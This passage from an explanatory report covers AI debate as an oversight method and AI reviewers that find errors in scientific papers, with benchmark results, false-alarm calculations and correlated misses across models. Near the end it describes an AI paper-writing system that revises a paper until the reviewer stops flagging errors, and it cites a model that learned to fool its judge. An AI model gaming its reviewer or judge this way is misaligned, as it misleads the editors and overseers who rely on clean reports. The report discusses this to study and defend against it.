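The debaters in these experiments argued about digits, stories, programs with tests, logic puzzles, mathematics problems with known answers, and facts about existing technology. None of the experiments used a research claim whose truth had taken a lot of work to establish. Researchers need known answers to score the judges, and answers that are easy to obtain let them run thousands of debates. The experiments therefore measure whether a judge can recognise an answer that somebody already has, and give almost no information about whether debaters would find the flaw in a claim that nobody has settled.

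For such a claim, the critic might not have the advantage over the judge that was decisive for Elasky and colleagues. When experts discussed MATZOV's attack in its first week, they argued about the cost of memory, and nobody raised the independence assumption that later turned out to be false. Two AI debaters who also overlooked that assumption could have debated memory honestly, and the judge would have learned nothing about the flaw.

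Debate could still be useful for deciding which expensive test to run. The theory allows the judge to check one step, and that step could be a measurement. The defect in the seventh byte of the AES fingerprint would make a good test case. Researchers could remove the appendix that reveals the defect and have Alice argue that the fingerprint carries enough information to reject wrong keys. Bob would try to refute her and choose one measurement for the judge to run.

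Bob would win if he asked for matches on the first seven bytes among 3 billion samples, with the extra zero included. If he asked for only a million samples, or stopped at six bytes, Alice would probably win. The debaters would have to be models whose training data ended before 28 July 2026, when Anthropic announced the attack.

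## AI reviewers that look for errors in papers

In the debate experiments by Elasky and colleagues, nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. A judge can get such a critique much more cheaply by asking a model to list the mistakes in the paper. This usually costs less than three dollars, and unlike a proof assistant, it works on ordinary prose.

Two measures of an AI reviewer's quality are recall, the share of real errors that it finds, and precision, the share of its reported errors that are real. A reviewer with low recall lets wrong claims through, which is a failure of soundness, while one with low precision casts doubt on correct claims, which is a failure of completeness.

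### From 21% of confirmed errors to about 70% of planted ones

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents SPOT, a benchmark of 83 papers with 91 known errors. The candidate papers had either been withdrawn by their authors from the preprint server arXiv or been criticised by readers on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research. SPOT includes only errors that the paper's own authors acknowledged. Of these, 32 led to a retraction and the rest to a published correction.

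OpenAI's o3, the best of ten models, found 21.1% of the listed errors. Only 6.1% of the errors it reported were on the list, so a reader would have had to check about 15 wrong reports for every right one. A report of a real error also counted as wrong if the error was not on the list, but Son and colleagues thought such cases very unlikely.

A year later, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues tested AI reviewers on 29 of these errors, all in equations or proofs (*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, 2026). Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them in a single pass. Google's tool, which runs the same model on separate parts of the paper and uses more computation on the difficult ones, found 26, or 89.7%.

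Jayaram and colleagues compare these results with SPOT's 21.1%, which makes the progress look larger than it was. That figure covers every type of error, including duplicated images, of which o3 found none. With four attempts, o3 had already found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs. The newer test also used a more flexible grader and has no reported precision. The retractions were public before Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, so some of them may have been in the model's training data.

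Other researchers avoid that last problem by planting new errors in papers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) put 357 errors into preprints that appeared after the models' training data ended. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers, and *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) covered eight fields, from econometrics to genomics.

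| Test | Papers | Errors found by the best system | Errors found by all systems together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 15 | 70.6% | – |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 15 | 81.1% | – |
| Litvak, psychology | 10 | 71% | 93% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, eight fields | 24 | 71.6% | 83.3% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the best single model in every row, though newer models may well do better. The instructions matter almost as much as the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 2% of the mathematical errors in the astrophysics papers when Zubeldia and colleagues asked it for an ordinary referee report, and 45% when they gave it detailed instructions on what to check.

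The systems were best at checking numbers, where the top score was 91% in both fields. They were worst at noticing when a paper misdescribed another paper it cited. In astrophysics, the best score on those errors was 47%, by Zubeldia and colleagues' own system, Skepthical, which is required to open the cited papers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could have downloaded them but never did.

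Nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble real ones. Litvak's first set of planted errors was so easy to find that he had to replace it. Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of their planted errors by hand and judged only 33 to be clear errors, so their recall figures may be somewhat too low.

All seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were omissions. In one paper, he deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence. Omissions matter a lot for attacks that nobody can run, because much of the evidence consists of tests the authors chose. If Nasr and Carlini had left out their appendix on the AES fingerprint, a reviewer would have had to notice that they had measured only the version without the added zero.

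### Cryptography proofs

Aumasson asked language models to look for bugs in the security proofs of papers from EUROCRYPT 2026, a leading cryptography conference, and they found issues in most of them. He concluded that the proofs were incorrect, though the results might still hold. He gave no count and did not explain how he confirmed the bugs, so his report is a reason to check proofs with models but does not show how well they do it. He also expects models to find errors in estimates of the resources attacks require, but he did not report trying this.

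In a better-documented case, Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev claimed in a preprint to have built a SNARG, a very short proof that a computation is correct, from a standard assumption about lattices. According to zkSecurity's *When LLM Review Cryptography Papers*, cryptographers celebrated the result, but a few days later Guan announced a bug that she and Yogev did not know how to fix.

*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) describes how Google's model found the flaw. The security proof needed a property called perfect consistency, but the construction did not satisfy Guan and Yogev's own definition of it. Two outside cryptographers, Aayush Jain and Zhengzhong Jin, reviewed their paper and agreed that the gap was fatal. They also noted that the model had raised other, less relevant issues. Guan and Yogev then removed the main claim from the paper.

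A reader can find this kind of error by comparing two passages. The inconsistent table size in the AES timing calculation is another example, and current models would have a good chance of catching it. MATZOV's independence assumption would have been harder to catch, because a model trained on earlier papers that relied on it might well not have flagged it.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose an editor receives 1,000 papers, and 50 of them contain an error that overturns the main result. An AI reviewer flags 70% of the flawed papers and 20% of the sound ones.

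| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed papers | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Sound papers | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 225 | 775 | 1,000 |

Only 35 of the 225 flagged papers, or about 16%, are flawed. Of the papers that weren't flagged, 15 are flawed, or 1.9%. Because 5% of all papers are flawed, the editor learns something from either result. But rejecting every flagged paper would mean rejecting more than five sound papers for each flawed one.

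Catching more of the flawed papers barely changes the chance that an alarm is real. If the reviewer caught 90% of them, 19% of its alarms would be real. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 20% to 2% at the original recall would raise that share to 65%. The share also depends on how many papers are flawed. If 300 of the 1,000 were flawed, 60% of the alarms would be real at the original rates, but the reviewer would miss 90 flawed papers.

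The rates in this example are roughly those of Skepthical in astrophysics. It found 71% of the planted errors and made three clearly false reports on 15 papers without planted errors, so at most three of the 15 (20%) received a false alarm. The sample is small, and Skepthical's own mathematics module determined whether reports about mathematics were false. Across the stronger systems, Zubeldia and colleagues judged 30% of the mathematical reports false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, so an editor should be most careful with mathematical reports.

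Skepthical made 106 reports on those 15 papers, about seven per paper, and the checks found few that were clearly false. Most papers contain some real but minor mistake. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted? (2026)*, one open model found "clear errors" in almost every published article it read. A reviewer is therefore useful as a filter only if it can separate errors that change the conclusion from those that don't. Recall on planted errors doesn't measure that skill.

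Rare errors cause the same problem for narrower tools. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests software that looks for invented references. It shows that if 2% of references were fake, more than 19 out of 20 flags from some tools would be false alarms. Even a tool that caught every fake would have that false-alarm rate if it also flagged 39% of the real references.

### Reviewers that miss the same errors

Using several reviewers improves recall only if they miss different errors. If three reviewers each miss 30% of errors, together they miss 2.7% when their misses are independent and 30% when they all miss the same ones.

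A rough calculation from Litvak's results suggests that AI reviewers tend to miss the same errors. The 11 systems he lists each missed between 29% and 70% of the errors. If their misses had been independent, about one error in 6,500 would have got past all 11, but seven out of 100 did. Like MATZOV's scores, the misses have a common cause, which is that omissions are hard for every model to notice.

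Running the same model again should help even less, but the evidence is mixed. Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times and found no additional errors, whereas o3's recall on SPOT rose to 37.8% with four attempts. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) tested proof checkers on 100 mathematics papers with errors that their authors had later corrected. Its system breaks a proof into small self-contained parts, checks each one, and counts an error if any run reports it. More runs found more of the known errors but also produced more reports that matched no known error. Some of those reports may have identified real errors that nobody had corrected yet.

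*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses (2026)* shows that repeated checks by a family of models cannot remove the errors that the family never catches. If those made up 7% of errors, three or four of the editor's 50 flawed papers would pass however many times the model read them. The same work cites a study in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors but caught the same errors when someone else presented them.

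Adding a reviewer model from another company can help find errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, with 150 errors planted in them. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from its being different from Claude.

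Models from different companies share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend, and that models used as judges favour models similar to themselves.

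These results may overstate the problem for reviewing, where a model has to notice an error and not just choose among a few tempting answers. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), the mistakes of three leading models overlapped by only 16% on one task and 21% on another. Zubeldia and colleagues found that Skepthical and Claude Code caught the same numerical errors about as often as chance would predict. The two use different methods and partly different models, so an editor who can afford only two AI reviews should probably choose reviewers that differ in both method and model.

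### More papers and the same number of reviewers

Jayaram and colleagues counted 45,354 submissions to the three largest AI conferences in 2025 and estimated 73,883 for 2026. They write that checking a theoretical paper's proofs line by line can take days. If three reviewers each spent one working day on every 2026 submission, the total would be nearly 900 years of full-time work. Reviewers at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, rarely check proofs in full.

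Jayaram and colleagues cite an estimate by the AI-detection company Pangram that 21% of the reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference were written entirely by AI, against the rules. ICLR (2025) responded that authors and reviewers must disclose their use of language models and are responsible for the output. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* now also requires reviewers who use AI for any part of a review to submit their own original assessment.

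Another large conference, ICML, let authors choose in 2026 between two sets of rules for their reviewers' use of AI. Even the more permissive set in ICML's *LLM Policy* forbids reviewers to ask a model about a paper's weaknesses, though they may use one to understand the paper. Yet before submission, ICML offered authors Google's tool, which looks for weaknesses. Other venues have gone further. The AAAI conference added a clearly labelled AI review to every main submission in 2026, and Litvak reports that two economics societies will add assessments from the commercial service Refine to their journals' submission process.

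Preprint servers have mostly tried to keep out work that nobody has read. In autumn 2025, arXiv began enforcing a rule that computer science surveys and position papers must already have passed peer review. 404 Media reported that it was receiving hundreds of surveys a month. In 2026, it introduced one-year bans for authors who submit unchecked AI output. A ban requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as invented references, according to CERN Courier (2026). The Next Web reported on a study which found that one in 2,828 papers had an invented reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in early 2026. Integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) supported the ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale.

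The NeurIPS conference used Pangram's detector to screen position papers. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing (2026)* reports that the detector wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human-written abstracts, but that its miss rate for AI-rewritten abstracts depended heavily on which model rewrote them. Such screens may reduce the reviewing load, but they don't check whether a paper is right. They can flag a correct paper because a model wrote it, and they will nearly always pass a paper written by a person even if it is wrong.

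### Using AI review as a filter

The best argument for having AI review a paper before experts read it is the low price. A review by Skepthical takes about 24 minutes and costs $2.41, and Litvak paid about 30 cents per paper to use GPT-5.5. Validating the AES attack took hundreds of hours, so a cheap review beforehand would have been worthwhile even if it had found only one mistake.

False alarms can use up the time the filter was meant to save, but how much they use depends on who has to check them. Authors know their own papers and can often dismiss a false report in minutes, whereas a referee might need hours. At STOC and ICML, only the authors saw the reports from Google's tool. Among those who answered a survey, 12% at STOC and 35% at ICML said the tool had found a theoretical problem that took more than an hour to fix. Only 56% at STOC and 65% at ICML considered its feedback mostly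 or entirely factual. The survey covered 857 people, while the tool reviewed more than 4,700 submissions, and authors who liked it may have been more likely to answer.

The main argument against relying on AI review is that people may treat a clean report as proof that the paper is right. Zubeldia and colleagues warn of this false confidence, because a system that checks numbers well may be poor at checking citations. An editor could guard against it by having experts read every paper and using the reports only to give them more questions. That is safer, but it saves much less time. If the editor in the example had experts read only the 225 flagged papers, the experts would do 78% less reading but miss 15 of the 50 flawed papers. That might be acceptable for a conference, but hardly for a claimed attack on a widely used cipher.

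Authors could also revise a paper until the AI reviewer stops reporting errors, whether or not they have fixed them. An AI system that writes papers could do this hundreds of times, much as the model trained by Kenton and colleagues learned to fool its judge. Editors can make this harder by using a reviewer that authors cannot query in advance, preferably from a different company. Editors would still depend on a handful of companies, which Zubeldia and colleagues list as a risk in itself.

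*Do large language models scrutinise what they review? (2026)* concludes that current models may be useful for writing comments under human oversight but are not suitable for scoring or screening papers. It tested only two models on papers from one venue, and the best systems in the later tests would probably do better. But those tests counted the errors a system found, which doesn't show whether it can decide which papers deserve an expert's time.

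People and models also comment on different things. Nguyen and colleagues compared AI comments with official conference reviews. People wrote only 39% of all the comments, but 80% of those about a paper as a whole, such as its novelty. The models' comments concentrated on technical details. This supports having a model check the details first, so that experts can spend more time on what a claim means.

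Human referees also miss errors, but none of the three tests with planted errors gave them the altered papers. The tests therefore can't show whether a model that finds 70% of the errors does better or worse than the referees it would assist.
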